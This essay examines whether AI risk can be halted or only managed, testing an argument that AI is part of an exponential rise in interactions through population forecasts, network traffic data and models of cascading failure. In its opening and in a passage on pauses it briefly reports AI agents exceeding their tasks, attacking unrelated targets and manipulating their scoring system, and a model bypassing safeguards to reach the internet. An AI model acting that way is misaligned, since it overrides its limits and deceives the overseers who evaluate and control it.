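# Can AI risk be stopped or only managed? The argument from rising interaction density

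## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm because someone misuses them, they fail in ordinary use, or their makers lose control of them. People who take this risk seriously disagree about what to do. Some want to halt development of the most capable systems. Others expect development to continue whatever governments and companies decide, and would put all effort into making the harm less likely or less severe. In one argument for the second view, AI is the latest stage in a very long growth of contacts and data flows among people, organisations and machines. This argument seems to have no founding text. Its ideas come from complexity science (the study of systems whose many parts keep affecting one another), research on threats to human survival, and online discussion.

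The dispute mostly concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Developers produce such a model by training it on large amounts of data, and they measure the effort as training compute: the number of arithmetic operations the training takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). In four years, according to Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, so this is an insider's account. Developers also run models as AI agents, systems that take sequences of actions with tools and have limited human direction at each step. In 2026 a group of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, reportedly went beyond their assigned tasks, attacked unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that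 was scoring them. The episode involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and did little tangible damage, by the summary in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

### The premises

In numbered form the argument runs as follows.

1. Interactions among people, organisations and machines, and the data flows between them, grow exponentially, that is, by a roughly constant factor in each equal period.
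2. AI is one instance of that growth.
3. Risk rises with interaction density.
4. Nobody can halt the growth.

Therefore people can only manage AI risk.

The claim about growth is empirical, and counts of messages, links or traffic can test it. The claim about risk is also empirical, but it relies on models, such as those of the complexity scientist Dirk Helbing on how failures spread through networks. Interaction density is the number of interactions among a set of people, organisations or machines per unit of time, relative to the size of the set. Some models use the share of possible links that exist. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, so if nine pairs are in contact, the density is 0.2. The total number of interactions can grow without density growing. If a network doubles in size while each member keeps the same number of contacts, the number of links doubles and the share of possible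 links roughly halves.

"Risk" also needs defining. Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part of a system affects another. A cascade is a failure that triggers further failures in connected parts. Systemic risk is the risk that connected failures bring down a large part of a system, as opposed to the risk of independent local failures. The hazard rate, the usual measure of risk over time, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. More interaction could plausibly raise one of these and lower another.

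Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies a related idea to AI. In his model, AI brings a series of harms, such as disinformation and a greater concentration of wealth and power, and these harms worsen one another until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. The model supports the density premise only indirectly, because it describes interactions among harms rather than among people or machines.

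Whether AI is an instance of the general growth depends partly on how it is classified. AI systems certainly add to data flows, but some of their dangers have little to do with density. For example, a model that helped one person to build a biological weapon would be dangerous even in a sparsely connected world. Classifying AI as part of the general growth can also serve a rhetorical purpose. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2024, and argues that both present artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) as the natural outcome of long-accumulating progress. Altman's essay traces it to "thousands of years of compounding scientific discovery". Describing AGI this way implies that people did not choose to build it and could not have chosen otherwise.

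The claim that nobody can halt the growth is a prediction about social choice. Its strongest form rests on technological determinism, the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and social choice has little effect on its course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) grants that determinist thinking is somewhat useful for identifying physical limits and probable paths for AI, but objects that it understates how institutions and interests shape those paths. A weaker form assumes only race dynamics, the incentives that lead competitors to cut safety or restraint because each fears that the others will get ahead. One source of that fear is the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine.

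Believing a premise about choice can help make it true. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) concludes that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The premise "cannot be halted" may also be false in 2026 and true some years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI, even if by then they widely agree that they should, as chips spread to more countries, methods for training across scattered hardware improve, and companies automate AI research itself. It also says that nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much.

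### Heylighen on friction and control

The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen gave the clearest early statement of most of this in *Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (2002), which was about technological progress in general. He argues that competition favours whoever gets more output from the same input, so efficient methods spread, and he therefore thinks the trend is unstoppable. He calls doing ever more with less "ephemeralization", a word he borrows from the designer Buckminster Fuller. He estimates that messages travelled at about 0.03 bits per second by letter on horseback, about 3 by telegraph, about 60,000 by an ordinary modem of around 2002, and billions by the best fibre-optic lines.

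Greater efficiency means less friction, which Heylighen defines as any loss of energy, material or information between a cause and its effect. With less friction, causes that once had only local effects now have distant ones. A hard billiard ball rolls when a cue strikes it, while a ball of clay absorbs the same blow and barely moves. In a row of balls, friction determines how far the effect of one stroke travels. Heylighen gives no formula, but if each link in a causal chain passes on a fraction *f* of the effect it receives, then *f*ⁿ of the original effect remains after *n* links. After thirty links, about a tenth of one per cent remains if *f* = 0.8, and about a fifth remains if *f* = 0.95.

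Unwanted effects travel down the same chains. Heylighen's example is the Belgian dioxin scandal, in which contaminated vegetable oil got into animal feed. Chickens ate the feed, and people all over the country had eaten the meat and eggs before anyone discovered the poison. Because the food chain was efficient, very little diluted or delayed the poison.

Other effects grow at each step. Heylighen imagines a computer virus that doubles the number of infected machines every day. After ten days it has infected about a thousand machines, enough for specialists to notice and diagnose it. After twenty days it has infected about a million, and large parts of the network may have shut down. Defenders therefore have ten days to respond, or one day on a network ten times as fast.

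In this account, lower friction makes events in a single chain of causes harder to control, but not necessarily harder to predict. In a web of causes, where each event has several effects and some of them feed back, the number of factors behind any one outcome rises sharply and prediction fails too. People try to compensate by gathering more information, but the brain can keep only about seven items in working memory at once, so the gap widens between what a good decision requires and what the person making it can take in.

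Heylighen concludes that because the "basic thrust of progress cannot be stopped", societies will have to develop "suprahuman systems" that join people and information technology. A companion paper describes such a system as a "global brain". In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) likewise argues that less friction and more complex interactions call for a stronger collective capacity to process information and keep control.

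Each step is plausible, but the argument is conceptual, and its examples do not measure how much control societies have lost overall. It also fits the AI argument imperfectly. Heylighen treats computing largely as part of the remedy, so anyone who accepts that remedy and also counts AI as part of the dangerous trend has to manage the trend with more computing. Heylighen also describes people putting friction back. In the stock-market crash of 1987, trading programs sold because prices were falling, which pushed prices lower, and the investigators recommended building delays into the programs. The economist James Tobin proposed a tax to discourage fast currency speculation. Each measure would slow one dangerous process without stopping progress as a whole. "Nobody can halt AI" therefore does not follow from "nobody can halt the growth" alone, because people can restrain one part of a trend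 while the rest continues.

A looser version of the argument, which does not appeal to efficiency, circulates in online discussion in 2026. Its proponents claim that AI will not be stopped, any more than climate change will, because people do not respond rationally to dangers of this kind. They say conventional control is already out of reach, and people have only a short time in which they might still establish communication and cooperation with AI systems, as fellow parts of one complex system. This goes well beyond Heylighen, who expected better collective tools to restore some control. It is also less well supported. People often handle slow or unfamiliar dangers badly, but this does not show that they always will.

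### Stopping, pausing, slowing and managing

Stopping means ending a line of AI development, or holding it below a set level, indefinitely. A law with no expiry date that banned training any model with more than a fixed amount of compute would do this. A pause is a temporary halt to a specified activity, such as a training run or a release. For example, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation, as reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

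A slowdown reduces the pace of development without ending it, and it is coordinated when several developers or states do it by agreement. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is a small slowdown by one company. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Managing risk means letting development continue while reducing the probability or size of the harm. For example, Anthropic has decided to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine its safety practices with access like an employee's.

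These are degrees of intervention, and one organisation can use several at once. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Meanwhile, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale internal research, moved staff to safety work and dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. So it was pausing one activity and managing the rest, in addition to the 14-day wait.

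Whether a measure counts as a pause, a slowdown or a stop can also depend on what happens later. A pause that nobody lifts becomes a stop. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to limit how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety techniques mature. The proposal amounts to a slowdown if the techniques mature and a stop if they never do.

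Even if every premise of the numbered argument holds, it rules out only the most severe of these measures. People may still be able to change the speed of a process they cannot halt, and speed is what mattered in Heylighen's virus example, where a network half as fast would have given the defenders twice as much time.

### Four positions

The main positions in the debate combine a view on whether people can stop AI with a view on whether they can manage it.

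- *It cannot be stopped, so manage it.* Senator Richard Blumenthal took roughly this line in the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023–2024, where he said of a pause that he did not think it was going to happen, as *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) recounts.
- *It cannot be managed, so stop it.* An opinion article in Scientific American holds that the problem of controlling AGI has no solution, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, expects doom unless states cooperate on an unprecedented scale, in the reading of *The Stories We Govern By* (2025).
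- *Slow it so that it can be managed.* Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.
- *It neither can nor should be stopped.* Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes, favours fast and unconstrained development as the way to solve global problems.

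Blumenthal and the accelerationists both assume that AI is unstoppable, but they draw opposite conclusions about regulation. The assumption is convenient for both. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* observes that it makes the legislator's job easier. A senator who has ruled out slowing AI does not have to weigh the downsides of slowing it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, and UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. These interests do not make the assumption false, but they are a reason to ask for evidence.

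Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the same essay sets out Anthropic's voluntary restraints. These positions are consistent if he is rejecting only a pause across the whole field. He also thinks that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The blogger concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers the best current practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If that is right, extra time helps only if researchers use it to find new methods of control.

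## Which interactions and data flows are growing exponentially

If interactions and data flows grow exponentially, their doubling times should stay roughly constant, which anyone with a long enough series of measurements can check. Exponential growth follows dN/dt = aN, where N is the quantity, t is time and a is a constant. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about seven years for 10 per cent growth and one year for 100 per cent growth.

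### Three curves that look alike at first

An S-shaped curve begins like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. The standard version, the logistic curve, is dN/dt = aN(1 − N/C), where C is the ceiling. While N is small compared with C, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. Suppose both curves start at 1 per cent of the ceiling. After the exponential has doubled three times, it is at 8 per cent and the logistic is at 7.5 per cent, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After five doublings, they are at 32 and 24 per cent. After seven, the exponential has passed the ceiling, at 128 per cent, while the logistic has reached only 56 per cent and is slowing.

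Growth can also be faster than exponential. If dN/dt = aN², the solution is the hyperbola N = 1/(a(t₀ − t)), which becomes infinite at the date t₀. N doubles each time the time left until t₀ halves, so its doubling time keeps shrinking. A hyperbola 100 years from t₀ grows by about 11 per cent over the next ten years, close to the 10.5 per cent growth of an exponential with the same initial rate. After 90 years, however, the hyperbola has grown tenfold and the exponential about two and a half times.

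### Traffic, bots and tokens

International internet bandwidth is the capacity of the links that carry internet traffic between countries. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that it grew 23 per cent in the year to mid-2026, from 1,835 terabits per second (Brodsky, 2025). Brodsky works for TeleGeography, which measures telecommunications networks. Growth was also 23 per cent the year before, so the series looks exponential over this short period.

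Global internet bandwidth has not grown exponentially over the longer period, because its growth rate has fallen. Cablefax's *Bad News, Good News for Global Internet Capacity* reports growth of 68 per cent in 2008 and 40 per cent in 2012. Capacity's *Global internet bandwidth close to 1Pbps in 2022, finds TeleGeography* gives an average of 29 per cent a year for 2018 to 2022. The doubling time was about sixteen months at the 2008 rate and is now more than three years. Even so, operators added more than five times as much capacity in the latest year as the whole world had in 2012.

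Growth in total bandwidth demand has slowed too, from 45 per cent in 2020 to 29 per cent in 2024, according to TeleGeography's *Sample our Transport Networks insight*. Growth tends to slow as markets mature, and LACNIC's *Bandwidth demand continues to grow at slower rates* forecasts that the slowdown will continue in Latin America.

The international figures miss some data flows. Large content and cloud companies carry a rising share of traffic on private networks. They also store copies of popular material near users, so less of that material crosses borders. Data volume is also a poor measure of interactions, since one high-definition film moves more data than thousands of text messages.

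AI has had little effect on these totals so far. Brodsky cites a study by the company AppLogic in which AI traffic grew 90 per cent on fixed and 80 per cent on mobile networks during 2025, but was still negligible beside video streaming and social media. Mauldin, in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, likewise describes demand not directly tied to AI as massive and still growing.

Bots, or automated programs, produce about half of internet traffic, according to HKS Student Review's *Wrangling with Explosive AI Growth*, which takes the figure from a 2023 report by the security company Imperva. One figure is not enough to calculate a growth rate or doubling time. The share can also double only once from 50 per cent, even if bot traffic keeps growing exponentially. If bot traffic doubled every year while human traffic stayed the same, the bots' share would follow an S-curve, rising from 50 per cent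 to 67, 80 and then 89 per cent.

The fastest growth is in tokens, the small units of data, such as fragments of words, that an AI model processes. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. Some of these tokens pass through Google's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. The API handled seven billion tokens a minute according to the *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and nearly 32 billion a year later according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

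| Series | Period | Growth | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International bandwidth | 2018–2022 | 29% a year | 2.7 years | Capacity |
| International bandwidth | 2022–2026 | 23% a year | 3.3 years | Brodsky |
| International traffic | 2022–2026 | 24% a year | 3.2 years | Brodsky |
| AI traffic, fixed networks | 2025 | 90% | 13 months | Brodsky |
| Google tokens, all services | May 2024–May 2025 | about 49-fold | 2 months | Pichai |
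| Google tokens, all services | May 2025–May 2026 | about 7-fold | 4 months | Pichai |
| Google tokens, API only | year to autumn 2026 | about 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | Alphabet, Rijo |
| Google tokens, API only | latest three months | 40% | 6 months | Rijo |

Even the token series does not grow by a constant factor, since its doubling time lengthened from about two months to about four. It also overstates the growth in interactions. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that token counts mostly reflect computing effort. Models that reason at length before answering use far more tokens per answer. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* reports that one version of Google's Gemini Flash used about 17 times as many as its predecessor.

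Requests are closer to the interactions the premise describes. Pichai says that daily requests to Google's Gemini app grew more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while its monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled, so density rose as well as volume. But this is a single app at an early stage of adoption, and Google chose which numbers to publish.

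Older kinds of interaction have levelled off. World trade rose for decades as a share of world output but has shown no clear upward trend since about 2008. Some flows grow exponentially for a time, but the fastest-growing ones in 2026 are also the newest, and exponential growth is hardest to tell from an S-curve in its early stages.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

World population is a much longer series, and researchers once fitted it to a curve with no ceiling at all. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published the result in the journal *Science*. They started from a contrast between people and fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so growth per fly falls as their number rises, and the population follows an S-curve. People communicate and form coalitions, and the authors supposed that a larger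 population would therefore cope better with dangers and improve its living conditions. On that assumption growth per head rises with population. They wrote it as a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants, which gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), with the solution N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87 (13 November 2026), give or take 5.5 years. Given that margin of error, the exact day was partly a joke, and Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* says it was supposedly von Foerster's birthday. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7 per cent.

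Because k is almost 1, growth is almost proportional to N², which connects the forecast to the argument about interactions. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to N²/2 when N is large, so a population would grow in this way if each pair added, on average, the same amount to growth. The paper describes coalitions rather than pairs, and a good fit does not prove either mechanism. When growth is proportional to N², 1/N falls by the same amount every year, so there is a particular date when 1/N reaches zero and N becomes infinite.

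The formula gives a population of 179 billion for one year before t₀. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. The formula is not exponential, although UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) calls it that. Exponential growth from the formula's 1960 population, at its 1960 rate of about 1.5 per cent a year, would give about 7.5 billion by 2026, much closer to the actual figure.

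Von Foerster did not literally expect an infinite population, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the time, but his curve matched population growth well for decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted by UA.News, says it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. Umpleby's list of replies includes a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says population began to fall behind the curve in about 1993, although Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has it still ahead in 1994.

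By then the trend had been broken for about thirty years. The growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in 24ur's article. For the formula to hold, the rate had to keep rising, to about 3 per cent a year by 1993. Population size alone would have made the forecast look accurate long after its main assumption had failed.

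The data could not have settled the matter in 1960 either. The margin of 5.5 years covered uncertainty within the model but not the chance that the model was wrong. *End of the world in 2026?*, from the Lithuanian science site Mokslas plius, finds that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17. The site's *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds an S-curve term, and that version fits the population data too.

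The trend ended mostly because people began having smaller families. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because people were having more babies. Once more children survived, parents chose to have fewer, and contraception and the move to cities made that easier. HuffPost Greece's *Doomsday* adds education to the causes. The global birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level, and Origo cites United Nations projections that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Heylighen's *Contemporary Problems* (2000) blames most modern problems on the speed of change, but still describes the threat from population growth as "diminishing rapidly" because birth rates fall as societies develop.

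The 1960 paper argued that population would need a deliberate control mechanism, and it listed legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the proposals. It estimated that the birth rate had to fall by about half, which it later did. Some governments pushed the rate down, China's most forcefully, but it also fell where no government tried, as hundreds of millions of couples made separate decisions for their own reasons.

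Population growth accelerated for two thousand years, but that did not guarantee it would keep accelerating for another seventy. This is evidence against inferring that AI must keep advancing because interactions have always multiplied. It is much weaker evidence that governments can halt AI, because no one deliberately halted population growth. The incentives also differ, since couples often gained by having fewer children, whereas an AI company that trains fewer models expects to lose ground to its rivals.

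### Whether AI belongs to the same trend

HKS Student Review compares AI to earlier periods of growth that seemed boundless but flattened into S-curves. Scarce resources and diminishing returns slowed industrial growth. Human attention limited the internet's growth, because people have only so many hours to use it. The article argues that limits on power, chips and data will eventually slow AI too.

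Nothing physical keeps doubling for ever. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third, to $17 billion, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). Three more years at 47 per cent a quarter would bring it to about $1.7 trillion a quarter, more than thirteen times Alphabet's current quarterly revenue. Growth has to slow well before then, and Digitec names the computing power Anthropic has bought as one likely limit.

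But the S-curve objection doesn't establish how high the ceiling is or when growth will slow. Early data cannot show whether AI capability will flatten after two more doublings or after twenty, and the two cases would call for very different policies. Human attention may also not limit interactions among AI agents, since they can exchange messages that no person reads. HKS Student Review suggests that network activity among them could grow in proportion to n! (n factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). That is too high if it refers to links between pairs, because ten agents form only 45 pairs, while 10! is 3,628,800.

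The premise that AI is one instance of rising interaction is a claim about what causes AI progress. The main causes are more compute, better algorithms and the investment that pays for both. Google's capital spending was $31 billion in 2022. Alphabet expects to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), so spending has doubled about every eighteen months. Executives decide on this spending and investors can object to it, and TheWrap describes Wall Street as increasingly hesitant.

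Data flow is partly an input to AI, as training data, and partly a result of it. Using AI can also help developers improve it. Pichai says that Google's internal developer tools went from processing half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May, and that work at this scale helped the company improve Gemini 3.5.

Interaction and AI progress have not sped up and slowed down together recently, though one would expect them to if rising interaction were the main cause of AI progress. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. HKS Student Review reports METR's 2025 estimate that this length doubles roughly every seven months, and METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Over much the same period, growth in international bandwidth slowed slightly. Restraining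 AI would also take different measures from restraining interaction. A large cut in international internet traffic would probably do little to a training run on a company's own network, while a cut in the supply of advanced chips would slow AI without affecting most other communication.

Calling AI an instance of the trend mostly just classifies it, but the 1960 model suggests one deeper resemblance. In that model, more people produced better technology, which supported more people, until richer families began to have fewer children and broke the loop. AI companies have a similar loop, in which revenue buys chips, chips make better models possible, and better models bring in revenue. Shortages of power, chips or money might break this loop, and so might decisions by the fairly small number of companies and governments that control these resources.

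## How denser connections turn small failures into large ones

Premise 3 claims that denser connections make harm more likely or more severe. Growth in interactions matters for AI risk only if that is true. Most of the support for the claim comes from mathematical models in which a small disturbance grows as connections multiply. The conditions under which this happens differ from model to model, and in some models extra connections make a system safer.

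### Possible pairs and actual links

The simplest argument starts from the number of possible pairs among n members, n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n. If every pair had the same small chance of causing trouble, the expected trouble would grow just as fast.

However, most possible pairs never interact. Relationships take effort to build, so Watts (2002) expects networks of influence to be very sparse in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. If each member keeps the same number of contacts, the number of links grows only in proportion to the membership. The formula therefore gives the maximum number of links. A model of risk must also include how many links exist and what travels along them.

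### May's stability condition

Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, proposed such a model in 1972. In his model, complexity tended to make ecosystems less stable. Jacquet et al. (2016) recount that ecologists had supposed complexity might stabilise ecosystems, because complex ones such as tropical forests and coral reefs are common in nature.

May started with S components, such as the populations of S species, all at equilibrium. Each component alone would return to equilibrium after a disturbance, at a rate he set to 1. He then added interactions at random. Each component affects any other with probability C, and each effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical strength (standard deviation) of σ.

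Each component now feels the influence of about SC others. Because the signs are random, these influences partly cancel, much as random steps to the left and right do. Their combined size therefore grows with the square root of their number and comes to about σ√(SC). The component's own tendency to recover, which has size 1, works against this push. If the push is weaker, disturbances die out. If it is stronger, at least one pattern of disturbance feeds on itself and grows. The system is therefore almost certainly stable when

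σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when σ√(SC) exceeds 1, provided that S is large.

The exact proof uses eigenvalues, which give the rate at which each pattern of disturbance grows or decays. Allesina and Tang (2012) explain in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* that the eigenvalues of a large random system fill a circle centred on −1 with radius σ√(SC). A positive value means growth, so the system becomes unstable when the radius exceeds 1 and the circle extends past zero.

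A system with 100 components and σ = 0.2 is stable if C = 0.2, where each component is affected by about 20 others and σ√(SC) is 0.89. It is unstable if C = 0.3, where each is affected by about 30 others and σ√(SC) is 1.10. The boundary is at C = 0.25. A modest increase in density can therefore turn a system that absorbs every small disturbance into one that amplifies some of them, with little warning.

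Link strength matters more than density in this formula, since halving σ allows four times as many links. At σ = 0.1, the same 100 components would remain just inside the stable range with 99 per cent of all possible links present. Adding components does not by itself make a system less stable. If a system at σ = 0.2 grows from 100 to 1,000 components while each is still affected by about 20 others, C falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and σ√(SC) stays at 0.89. So May's result supports premise 3 only if "density" means contacts per member and those contacts do not weaken as their number grows.

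Links may well weaken as they become more numerous. May noted that species with many links in natural ecosystems tend to have weak ones, and people have limited attention to divide among their contacts. Suppose the strengths of a member's links always add up to 2. With four contacts, each link has strength 0.5 and σ√(SC) is 1, the boundary of stability. With sixteen contacts, each has strength 0.125 and σ√(SC) falls to 0.5. Under that assumption, adding contacts makes the system more stable.

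The assumption of random links matters just as much. In a predator–prey pair, the two effects have opposite signs. More rabbits feed more foxes, and more foxes leave fewer rabbits, so the loop corrects itself. When both effects have the same sign, as between two competitors or two species that help each other, the loop reinforces a disturbance. Allesina and Tang calculated that, for C = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a random system becomes unstable at 41 species, a mixture of competition and mutual help at 15, and a system of predators and prey only at 303.

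More realistic structure can make a system less stable. When Allesina and Tang arranged predators and prey according to a standard model of real food webs, the largest system with at least an even chance of stability fell from 314 species to 149. The equivalent figure for a random system was 50. Dividing species into separate groups can make stability much more likely. In an example of May's, 12 species with 15 per cent of possible links had almost no chance of being stable. The chance rose to 35 per cent when the species were split into three separate groups of four, with 45 per cent of possible links within each group.

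"Unstable" here means only that a system starts to move away from its equilibrium after a small disturbance. The condition does not show whether the system then collapses or settles somewhere else. It also applies only near an equilibrium, and many natural systems probably never settle near one.

### The reproduction number of an epidemic

Epidemics give density a more direct role. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. In its simplest form,

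R = contacts per day × chance of transmission per contact × days infectious.

Someone who meets ten people a day, has a 2 per cent chance of infecting each and stays infectious for ten days infects two people on average. This average is called R. New cases double with each round of infection if R stays at 2, but if R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

Density has its largest effect close to the threshold, so an increase in contacts that hardly matters at R = 0.5 could be disastrous at R = 0.95. When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts from one case averages 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. That is two cases at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and a hundred at R = 0.99. In the example above, cutting daily contacts from ten to four would lower R to 0.8 and the average outbreak to five cases.

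But R also depends on the chance of transmission per contact and on how long an infected person meets others, and a fall in either can cancel a rise in density. If contacts double and the chance of transmission halves, R stays the same. A vaccine can reduce the chance of transmission, and isolation shortens the time during which an infected person meets others. People can also cut contacts directly, as they did in the COVID-19 pandemic.

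R also leaves out speed, which determined how long the defenders had to respond in Heylighen's computer virus example. Two outbreaks can have the same R even if a round of infection takes a week in one and a minute in the other.

The simple formula assumes that almost everyone is still susceptible and that people mix fairly evenly. But many contacts are repeated meetings within one household or workplace, where there are soon few people left to infect. A thousand extra meetings among the same ten colleagues spread a disease less than a few meetings between distant towns. Total interactions can therefore rise steeply while R increases only slightly.

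### From cooperation to crowd disasters

In the models so far, adding links of fixed strength only moves a system towards trouble. Helbing's 2013 simulation in *Globally networked risks and how to respond* gave a more complicated result. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each scores 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player scores 1 and the other scores 7. A player therefore scores one point more by refusing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both refused.

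Helbing put 50 simulated players on a ring of 100 sites, linked each site to its four nearest neighbours and then added more links at random. Every player began by refusing to cooperate. At each turn, a player played against its neighbours and had a 50 per cent chance of moving up to four steps to a more promising empty site. It then copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had scored higher, and sometimes changed its behaviour at random.

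Averaged over 100 runs, cooperation rose as links were added, then declined once density passed a threshold. The ring alone has about 4 per cent of all possible links, and Helbing's graph runs up to 30 per cent, or about 30 links per site. The payoffs may explain the reversal. Some extra links help cooperators find one another and score 6 points a game. With too many links, almost every group of cooperators has a non-cooperator next to it. That non-cooperator scores 7 points against each of them, and the others then copy it.

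The simulation is evidence that adding connections can become harmful past a threshold, even where it helped at first. It is weak evidence about where any real society stands relative to such a threshold, because different payoffs or rules for moving could shift the threshold or remove it. The simulation also measures a gradual loss of cooperation, whereas premise 3 concerns catastrophes.

Crowd disasters fit the premise better, because people die in them and density itself makes the interactions stronger. People in a loose crowd can step aside, but in a dense one their bodies press together and transmit forces that add up and keep changing direction. Helbing calls the result a "crowd quake", in which waves of movement make people stumble, others fall over them, and those who cannot get up may suffocate. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Above a critical density, the crowd amplifies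 small movements that would have died out in a looser one, and some attempts to control it can make matters worse.

In May's terms, σ rises with the number of contacts, and the two reinforce each other. But this depends on the physics of bodies in a limited space. A person who receives twice as many messages doesn't usually feel each one twice as strongly. The crowd example therefore shows how premise 3 could be true of one kind of density, but it applies to communication only where more messages also make the effect of each one stronger.

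Electricity grids show how spare capacity affects a cascade. In *Systemic Risks in Society and Economics*, Helbing (2010) describes a blackout that began when operators in northern Germany disconnected a power line to let a ship pass. Other lines overloaded and shut down, and parts of Europe lost power. Suppose two grids each have ten lines that share a load equally, and each line can carry 100 units. In the first grid, each line carries 80 units, so if one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each and the grid survives. In the second, each line carries 95 units, so one failure pushes the rest to nearly 106 and they all fail.

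Spare capacity tends to disappear when nothing goes wrong. A long period without failures can persuade managers that their safety standards are needlessly expensive, so they lower them until an ordinary disturbance becomes a disaster. Then they raise the standards again, and Helbing expects the cycle to repeat. Such cost-cutting raises the risk even if density does not change.

### Perrow's normal accidents

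The sociologist Charles Perrow studied how failures combine inside a single organisation or plant. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania led him to the idea of a "normal accident". In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines this as an accident that happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected, and the effects spread through the system before anyone can stop them.

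Such an accident requires both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that operators have not planned for and cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that problems spread quickly from one part to another. If a complex system is loosely coupled, people may be surprised, but they have time to work out what is happening. Problems do spread quickly in a simple, tightly coupled system, but operators know which parts they will reach next.

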